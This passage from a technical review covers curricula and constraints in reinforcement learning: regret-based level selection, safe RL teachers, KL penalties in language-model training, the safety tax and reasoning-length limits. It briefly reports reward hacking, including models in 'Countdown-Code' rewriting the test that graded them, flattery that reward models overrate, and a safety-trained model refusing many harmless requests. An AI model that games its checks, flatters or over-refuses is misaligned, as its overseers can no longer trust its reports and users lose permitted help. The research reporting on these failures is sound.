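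PAIRED's poor results are surprising because it had outperformed random levels in tests by Dennis and colleagues. PAIRED agents solved the Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and the Maze in 18%, while agents trained on random levels solved neither. But the random levels contained at most 25 blocks, whereas PAIRED could place 50. When Jiang and colleagues allowed both methods 50 blocks, random levels worked better than PAIRED. Agents trained on random levels or with any of the replay methods then solved almost every test maze after about 500 million steps, so choosing levels carefully was unnecessary once the generator was rich enough.

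In a car-racing game, the agents trained on simple generated tracks and then drove 20 copies of Formula One circuits, which the generator could not have produced. Agents trained with Robust PLR again beat those trained on random tracks or with ordinary PLR. PAIRED ended up generating very easy tracks, apparently because its adversary found ways to favour the second agent with tracks that taught the first agent little. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) later reported that, with several fixes, including large entropy bonuses, PAIRED could match the replay methods.

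Dennis and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged hopper while an adversary pushed on its joints. They compared PAIRED's adversary with one that minimised the hopper's reward. For the first 300 rounds they capped the adversary's strength, and the hopper could learn against either one. After they removed the cap, the reward-minimising adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero, while PAIRED's kept the task solvable. The PAIRED policies also performed better when the hopper's mass and the friction changed after training.

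### When regret selects the wrong levels

An agent can have high regret even when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose the goal lies at one end of a T-shaped corridor and the agent cannot see which end. A policy made for only one version of this level walks straight to the goal, but an agent that must handle both versions can only guess, so its regret stays high however long it trains.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) shows how badly choosing levels by regret can narrow a curriculum. When T-mazes were available, robust PLR with an exact measure of regret trained on almost nothing else, and its agents did poorly on ordinary mazes. A refined method, ReMiDi, avoided this, and its agents solved more of the ordinary mazes. In another experiment, the adversary could blindfold the agent, and robust PLR chose blindfolded levels almost every time. Oddly, those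 agents still solved many of the test mazes.

In practice, algorithms have to estimate regret, and the estimates can be poor. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) collected 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. One common regret score did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often it already succeeded. As a result, much of the training went to levels the agent had mastered.

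Their own method scores a level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. By default, half of the training levels are drawn from the highest-scoring levels and half are random. The method beat random levels, PLR and ACCEL (a version of PLR that also makes small changes to high-scoring levels) in four environments. Because the agent also learns from random levels, leaving them out can't be essential to a good curriculum, even if the equilibrium theory suggests otherwise.

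Rutherford and colleagues tested each policy on the levels where it did worst, out of 10,000 new, solvable ones. This is stricter than averaging over a few hand-drawn mazes, but the levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so the test measures worst-case robustness only under familiar conditions.

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also found that existing scores miss challenging levels. They introduced a new score and a generator that gets more frequent feedback on the levels it builds. Together, these consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments.

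### Curricula that prevent accidents

Some curricula aim to reduce harm while the agent learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) use an automatic teacher that moves the agent to a safe state whenever the agent enters a danger zone. The teacher chooses which rescue rule applies at each stage of training and improves its choices based on how a series of agents learn.

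The method limits how often agents may need rescuing so that they don't rely on the teacher. Suppose the designer tolerates failure in 10% of episodes, and the danger zones surround every unsafe state. An agent that never fails in training and needs at most 0.1 rescues per episode on average will then meet the designer's limit without the teacher, because it can fail only after entering a danger zone, which it does in at most 10% of episodes.

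On a slippery grid with holes, a gentle rule moved the agent back one step, and a harsh rule sent it back to the start. Agents trained only with the gentle rule found the goal, but their performance levelled off because agents cannot recover from mistakes in the real task. Agents trained only with the harsh rule explored too little to find the goal. The best curriculum began with the gentle rule and then switched to the harsh one, and it also outperformed training without a teacher.

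In a moon-landing simulation, the teacher could keep the craft inside a narrow or a wide funnel above the landing pad. The next table shows how the trained policies performed without the teacher.

| Training | Final return | Failures in test | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 236.3 | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow funnel throughout | 183.0 | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel throughout | 210.6 | 17.6% | 3.4 |
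| Narrow, then wide | 233.8 | 10.5% | 1.6 |

The curriculum prevented nearly all the crashes in training and barely reduced the final return, but it did not make the finished policy safer. The teacher's schedule also worked for new agents with noisy sensors or a smaller network, but Turchetta and colleagues trained those agents from scratch. As with the walking recipe that transferred to a heavier robot, this shows that the training method is robust, but not that any one policy is.

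A curriculum that ignores safety can increase harm. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach distant goals without touching hazards. An existing method, CURROT, moved the practice goals steadily towards the final ones, straight across the hazardous area. Their method, SCG, first proposes goals that the agent can reach with few safety violations, then goals that earn high reward, and finally goals that approach the real targets. In a maze, SCG led the agent round the hazards.

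All the methods used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of zero. In the three main tasks, SCG's final policies had zero cost and the highest success rates. Agents that trained on the final goals from the start learned less reliably. In two tasks they also accumulated some of the largest violations, but in the maze they had the smallest of any method, perhaps because some became too cautious to go anywhere. Koprulu and colleagues tested the policies on their training goals, so the benefits are safer and more reliable learning.

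Designers can also run a curriculum in the opposite direction. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) starts with loose constraints and tightens them until they match those of deployment. This suits tasks where strict limits would keep the agent from ever discovering the goal. The agent can make damaging mistakes early on, so the method suits a simulator better than a real machine.

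### Does early restriction leave lasting habits?

An agent might keep the habits it learned under a restriction even after the restriction ends. One possible cause is primacy bias, a tendency to keep fitting early experience at the expense of later experience. Another is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things after long training.

The moon-landing experiment partly tests whether a restricted curriculum does lasting damage. Agents that started in the narrow funnel and later moved to the wide one ended within 3 points of agents that had never had a teacher, and 51 points above those that stayed in the narrow funnel. They failed slightly more often in the test than agents that had never had a teacher (10.5% against 7.9%), but among agents with noisy sensors they failed slightly less often (10.5% against 11.8%). If the narrow funnel had done lasting damage,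 the gap should have been clearer and more consistent.

However, the teacher chose when to switch by looking for the best final result, so the experiment provides little evidence about restrictions that end too late. At each switch, Turchetta and colleagues also reset the optimizer, the part of the algorithm that tracks recent updates, which may have helped the agents adapt. In the StarCraft battles, the network was already learning estimates for the finer actions while the army moved as one group, so it didn't have to start learning them late.

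Early experience can also have lasting benefits. When Koprulu and colleagues skipped SCG's safety phase in a box-pushing task, the agents still reached the highest typical success rate, but several runs ended with unsafe policies. All the agents finished on the same target goals, so the difference came from what they had practised first.

A more direct experiment would lift the same restriction after 10%, 50% or 90% of training, then give every agent the same amount of unrestricted practice. The baseline would be a new network with only that practice. If the agents restricted for longest learned more slowly than the new network, the cause would be either the restriction or the long training. Another group, trained for just as long without the restriction, could show which. Testing all the agents on unfamiliar levels would show whether any lasting habit also affects robustness.

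## Constraints in the training of language models

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from a very large collection of text, so it can usually write fluently and solve some problems. Designers therefore often limit how far further training moves it from that starting point. The model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and the whole response can be treated as a single action. The usual constraint is a KL penalty, which penalizes divergence from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

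### What the penalty does to a rare correct answer

With this penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, give the policy that does this best for a prompt x, where y is a response and r(x, y) is its reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The exponential multiplies each response's probability under the reference by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the number that makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

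Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The table shows how likely the best policy is to answer correctly.

| β | exp(1/β) | Reference correct 1 time in 100 | Reference correct 1 time in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027 | 0.000003 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.996 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | above 0.999 | 0.998 |

On the easier problem, where the reference model gives the correct answer with probability 0.01, the best policy at β = 1 is still wrong 97% of the time. Making the correct answer certain would require a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, and the resulting penalty would far exceed the reward of 1. A correct answer with probability p under the reference becomes more likely than not only when β is below about 1/log(1/p), which is 0.22 for the easier problem and 0.07 for the harder one. The penalty that keeps a model near familiar text can therefore also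 prevent it from reliably producing a rare correct solution.

As the penalty weight β approaches zero, the best policy gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. With no penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct solution earns the same reward as a varied one. A tiny penalty can thus favour variety without lowering accuracy, much as an entropy bonus favours keeping several routes open. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so this is only a tendency.

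### Rewards that a model can fool

Developers first wanted the penalty for rewards based on human ratings. Many qualities of a response, such as helpfulness, have no objective test, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate it. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* that the reward model typically learns from the reference model's responses, so its scores become unreliable for very different text. A policy can then earn a high score for responses that people would dislike, which researchers call over-optimisation. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list over-optimisation and the loss of general language ability among the main reasons for the penalty.

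The table above also applies if the response with probability 0.01 is flattery that the reward model overrates by one point, rather than a correct answer. A penalty with β = 1 holds the flattery's probability to 0.027, while β = 0.1 lets it rise to 0.996. No choice of β can both suppress the flattery and promote an equally rare good answer with the same score.

When a program scores a maths answer by comparing it with the known solution, the score is as reliable for unfamiliar reasoning as for familiar reasoning, so there is less reason to penalise distance from the reference model. But checkers can be wrong too, as when the models in *Countdown-Code* rewrote the test that graded them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. If a faulty checker accepts both a right answer and a wrong one, the formula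 multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the reference model.

A checker can also be too strict. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains models to operate apps and websites from recorded demonstrations. At each step, the model earns a reward only if it copies the demonstrated action, even when another action would also work. The paper proves that

chance of finishing the task ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

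where H is the number of steps, M is the chance of matching the demonstration and η is the chance of choosing another valid action. C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any screen more often than the demonstrations do. With 10 steps, C = 1 and M + η = 0.98, the model finishes at least 80% of the time. If the policy drifts until C = 2, the guarantee falls to 60%.

A KL constraint limits C, which is a reason to keep the policy close to one trained on the demonstrations. However, the proven limit is loose because it involves dividing by the frequency of the rarest screen in the data. With thousands of different screens, the limit would usually be too large to rule anything out.

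### Training with and without the penalty

DAPO, a widely used training method from 2025, has no KL penalty. Shah and colleagues report that its developers left the penalty out to make the model explore more and to save memory, since the penalty requires keeping a copy of the reference model. Mittal and colleagues cite four groups that found better performance without the penalty.

*Scaling Up RL* (Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) keeps the KL penalty. It argues that dropping the penalty suits models that have not yet learned from worked solutions, but that its own model already had, so the model's starting behaviour was worth preserving. In a short comparison, a penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the loss of variety in the model's responses. The full training run was not compared with a matched run without the penalty.

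The most useful evidence in these papers comes from experiments that change only the penalty. One is in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains a "senior" model to write answers jointly with a frozen "junior" one. For comparison, it also trains the senior alone, with a KL penalty towards the junior.

| Source | Training task | Penalties compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
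| Shah and colleagues | maths | β from 0.05 to 1 | stronger penalties did worse |
| Shah and colleagues | predicting what programs do | none, 0.1 | best without a penalty |
| Shah and colleagues | number puzzles, delayed updates | none, 0.005 | unstable without a penalty |
| Mittal and colleagues | maths | several β | weaker penalties did better and were steadier |
| *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | checkable problems | 0.001, 0.1 | 0.1 scored over 5 points below no penalty; 0.001 did no harm |
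| Ma and colleagues | dialogue, programming | none, 0.01 or 0.0001 | collapse without a penalty; early plateau with one |
| *GUI-Libra* | apps and websites | on, off | without it, training reward rose but test results fell |

The results conflict less when the penalties are compared by size. In the papers that give a value for β, the penalties that did clear harm had β of 0.05 or more, while those that helped had β of 0.01 or less. At β = 0.005, the formula multiplies a correct answer's odds by e²⁰⁰, so such a penalty would hardly restrict the final policy if training ran to the optimum. Its benefit must come mostly from making training more stable. In the experiment with delayed updates, the model learned from responses that older versions of itself had written, which makes each update less reliable.

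Only one of these comparisons varied the strength of the penalty and tested the models well outside the training subject. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems, then tested them on college biology, chemistry and physics as well as maths. Stronger penalties lowered performance in the untrained subjects too. This counts against the idea that keeping a model closer to a general-purpose reference protects its general ability, at least for a shift from maths to science questions. But these tests compared the penalised models only with each other and the original model, not with a model trained without a penalty.

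### Four ways to implement one penalty

Two papers that report the same β may have applied quite different penalties. The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, so algorithms estimate it from responses the model has just written. Shah and colleagues study two common estimates:

K1 = log(π / π_ref)

K3 = π_ref / π − 1 − log(π_ref / π)

Both estimates equal the true divergence on average. But training also requires the gradient, meaning how the divergence changes when the policy changes. The computed gradient depends on whether the programmer subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that the algorithm differentiates directly.

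Suppose there are only two possible responses. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives the first a probability of 0.8. At that point the true divergence rises by 1.39 per unit of the first response's probability, so a correct penalty should push that probability down with a strength of 1.39. The table compares the average push in this example with what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained the two models.

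| Implementation | Average push towards the reference | Training on maths |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 1.39 | stable, best scores |
| K3 in the loss | 1.88 | stable, lower scores |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | −0.49 | partial or complete collapse |

With K1 in the loss, the pushes from different samples cancel on average. The first response contributes 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and the second contributes −0.2 × 5 = −1, which leaves only noise. With K3 in the reward, the push in this example has the wrong sign, so it moves the policy away from the reference.

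GRPO, a popular algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, puts K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss gave Qwen relative gains of 6% in maths and 19% in the sciences. Llama's relative gains were 16% in maths and 4% in the sciences. Correcting the gradient helped both models, but it did not consistently help more outside the training subject.

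A biased implementation may cause some of the harm that papers attribute to KL penalties, but it can't explain all of the harm, because stronger penalties also did worse with the correct gradient.

### Moving the reference

A designer can keep the penalty but change the reference. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* sometimes replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. The penalty then fell to zero and grew again as the policy moved away from the new reference.

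Suppose training reaches the optimum at β = 1 before each reset. By the formula, a correct answer that starts with probability 0.01 reaches 0.027 after one stage, 0.07 after two, 0.60 after five and 0.996 after ten. Ten stages at β = 1 produce exactly the same policy as a single stage at β = 0.1. With regular resets, the penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each stage but not how far it can eventually move.

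The NVIDIA team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions for about 16,000 GPU hours. When they extended the initial run without a reset, scores on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. After a reset, with the other settings unchanged, validation scores kept improving. But each reset also restarted the optimizer, which may account for some of the recovery. Later resets coincided with other changes, including new training data, a penalty for responses that never ended and more responses per prompt.

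The finished model gained about 15 percentage points in maths, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles, though part of the puzzle gain came from learning to put answers in the required format. The results show that a model can keep improving for a long time under a weak penalty with resets, but they don't show that it became more robust, because all three subjects were in the training data.

Ma and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with an adaptive constraint. After the policy writes a response, the original model corrects it with as few changes as possible. The constraint pushes the policy towards the corrected version only if that version earns a higher reward. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, reward kept rising under the adaptive constraint while the policy moved steadily away from the original model. With a fixed penalty, the reward levelled off.

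They then trained a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on one set of problems and tested it on four others. The average score was 25.2% before this training, 29.3% after training with DAPO and 33.0% after training with DAPO and the adaptive constraint. Adding the constraint increased training time from 17.8 to 26.3 hours.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint. For programming, the correcting model receives the reward that the policy's answer earned, and its successful corrections become new worked examples. An unconstrained policy given the same corrected solutions might have improved just as much. The DAPO baseline may also have been constrained, because its settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01, although DAPO normally has no KL penalty. In the earlier tests, Ma and colleagues raised the learning rate until training with the fixed penalty began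 to collapse, then adjusted the penalty to restore stability. This suits their aim of studying large departures from the reference, but a lower learning rate might have shown a smaller difference.

### The safety tax

Safety training adds a different restriction by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects reasoning. They trained s1.1-32B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, on 1,000 examples of safe responses. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, contained a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained longer reasoning.

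| Model | Average on maths and science tests | Harmful answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

After losing 31 points with DirectRefusal, the model was worse at reasoning than before it had learned to reason at length. But Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses, so their results are only indirect evidence about constraints in reinforcement learning.

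The loss in reasoning ability is also avoidable in principle. Harmful requests and ordinary maths problems are different prompts, so a policy could refuse the former and solve the latter as well as before. The measured loss therefore comes from how the model learns. A plausible cause is that training on 1,000 examples of very short thought taught the model to think briefly about everything.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training harms reasoning because the examples are written in a style unfamiliar to the model. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. In a smaller version of the model, training on the original DirectRefusal examples reduced average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones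 reduced it only to 48.7%. The average safety score was 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the rewritten ones. Rewriting helped much less with another dataset, STAR-1, where reasoning accuracy was 40.7% with the original examples and 44.1% with the rewritten ones.

If unfamiliar style causes much of the tax, reinforcement learning should cause less of it, because the model learns from responses it wrote itself. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. After a short supervised stage with 100 prompts, the method uses reinforcement learning to reward safe reasoning, harmless content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and useful advice alongside a refusal. It trains on maths, programming and general-knowledge problems at the same time.

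SAVeR² also changes the updates when safety and reasoning conflict. Let g_s be the direction in which the safety reward would move the model's parameters, and g_r the direction that would improve reasoning. If the two point partly in opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of g_s:

g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−3, 4), the corrected safety update is (0, 4). A very small step in this direction neither helps nor harms reasoning. Larger steps can still harm it, and the calculation protects only the kinds of reasoning in the training batch.

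The comparison below uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. "Plain GRPO" is reinforcement learning with a single safety reward.

| Test | Before safety training | Plain GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 56.7 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.8 | 34.9 | 33.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 | 84.8 | 90.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 48.6 | 43.9 | 50.4 |
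| Average of these tests | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Average safety score | 44.0 | 78.7 | 92.8 |

Plain GRPO lowered scores by less than 4 points on average, far less than supervised training did in the other studies, although the models and tests differ. SAVeR² recovered most of that loss, but not on LiveCodeBench, where it stayed 6 points below the original model. Removing the correction for conflicts lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.5 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 1.2, so the correction seems to help a little. Training on reasoning problems alongside the safety prompts probably explains some of the rest of the recovery.

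The safety gains from SAVeR² persisted when attackers disguised their requests. On StrongReject, a set of harmful prompts, the original model responded safely to 52% of plain requests and about 49% of disguised ones. After SAVeR², it responded safely to at least 99% of each. This is good evidence that the model kept obeying the constraint when its inputs changed, and unlike many robot studies, the experiment included a baseline without the constraint.

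The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look harmful, which the reasoning tests don't measure. The original model refused 4.7% of these requests, while SAVeR² refused 47.7% without special training on harmless prompts and 22.3% with it. The scores in the table appear to come from the version without this special training, since its safety results match. That version could keep its ability in maths while becoming much less useful for borderline requests.

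### Limits on reasoning length

Long reasoning costs time and money, so designers also limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may write. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow a length stated in the prompt. The reward in training was

1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 × |requested tokens − tokens written|

The length penalty is soft. If the prompt asks for 512 tokens and the model writes 2,000, it loses about 0.45 points, so it gains by overrunning only if the extra reasoning raises its chance of a correct answer by more than about 45 percentage points. A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a maximum and gives shorter correct answers more reward.

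For a fair comparison, Aggarwal and Welleck also trained the same starting model without length targets, using the same cap of about 4,000 tokens per response. L1-Exact, the version trained to hit an exact length, scored about 1% lower than this comparison model, mainly because of hard contest problems, and L1-Max matched it. The length targets thus lowered scores very little, although the comparison model had also trained under the cap.

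With a limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than S1, which imposes the limit only at test time by cutting off the reasoning or making the model continue. L1 could plan for the limit because it had trained under one, while S1 often interrupted the reasoning halfway.

With answers of about 700 to 750 tokens, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four maths tests, against 41.0% for a related model not trained to reason at length. At slightly over 800 tokens, it scored 47.8%, against 45.6% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. These comparisons show that long-reasoning models can also give good short answers. However, L1's starting model had much more maths training than the related model, so the length limit doesn't explain all of the difference between them.

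Short length limits reduce accuracy most on hard problems. On the AIME contest, L1-Max scored 11.9% with about 860 tokens and 15.0% with about 1,060. On the easier MATH test, its score rose only from 78.3% with about 540 tokens to 79.4% with about 630. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so each doubling of length added a similar number of percentage points.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 only on maths but also tested it on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), law-school admission questions (LSAT) and general knowledge (MMLU). It approached or matched the comparison model trained without length targets, so by this measure the restriction made the model neither more nor less robust. Its control of length generalised less well, with an average error of 3% in maths, 21% on the science and law questions and 41% on general knowledge. Longer training reduced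 the error on the science and law questions to 11%. The largest errors on MMLU came when the prompt asked for long reasoning, which those questions rarely need.

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a later model trained with both of L1's reward rules. Its prompts set maximum lengths from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, whereas L1's targets went up to 4,000. The developers trained it for about 300 steps to match the requested length, then for about 100 steps to use fewer tokens where possible.

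A length limit during training does not necessarily keep a model's reasoning short after the limit is raised. The NVIDIA team limited its model to about 8,000 tokens per response for most of its training, then raised the limit to 16,000. The model adapted quickly, improving slightly on hard maths and more in other subjects.
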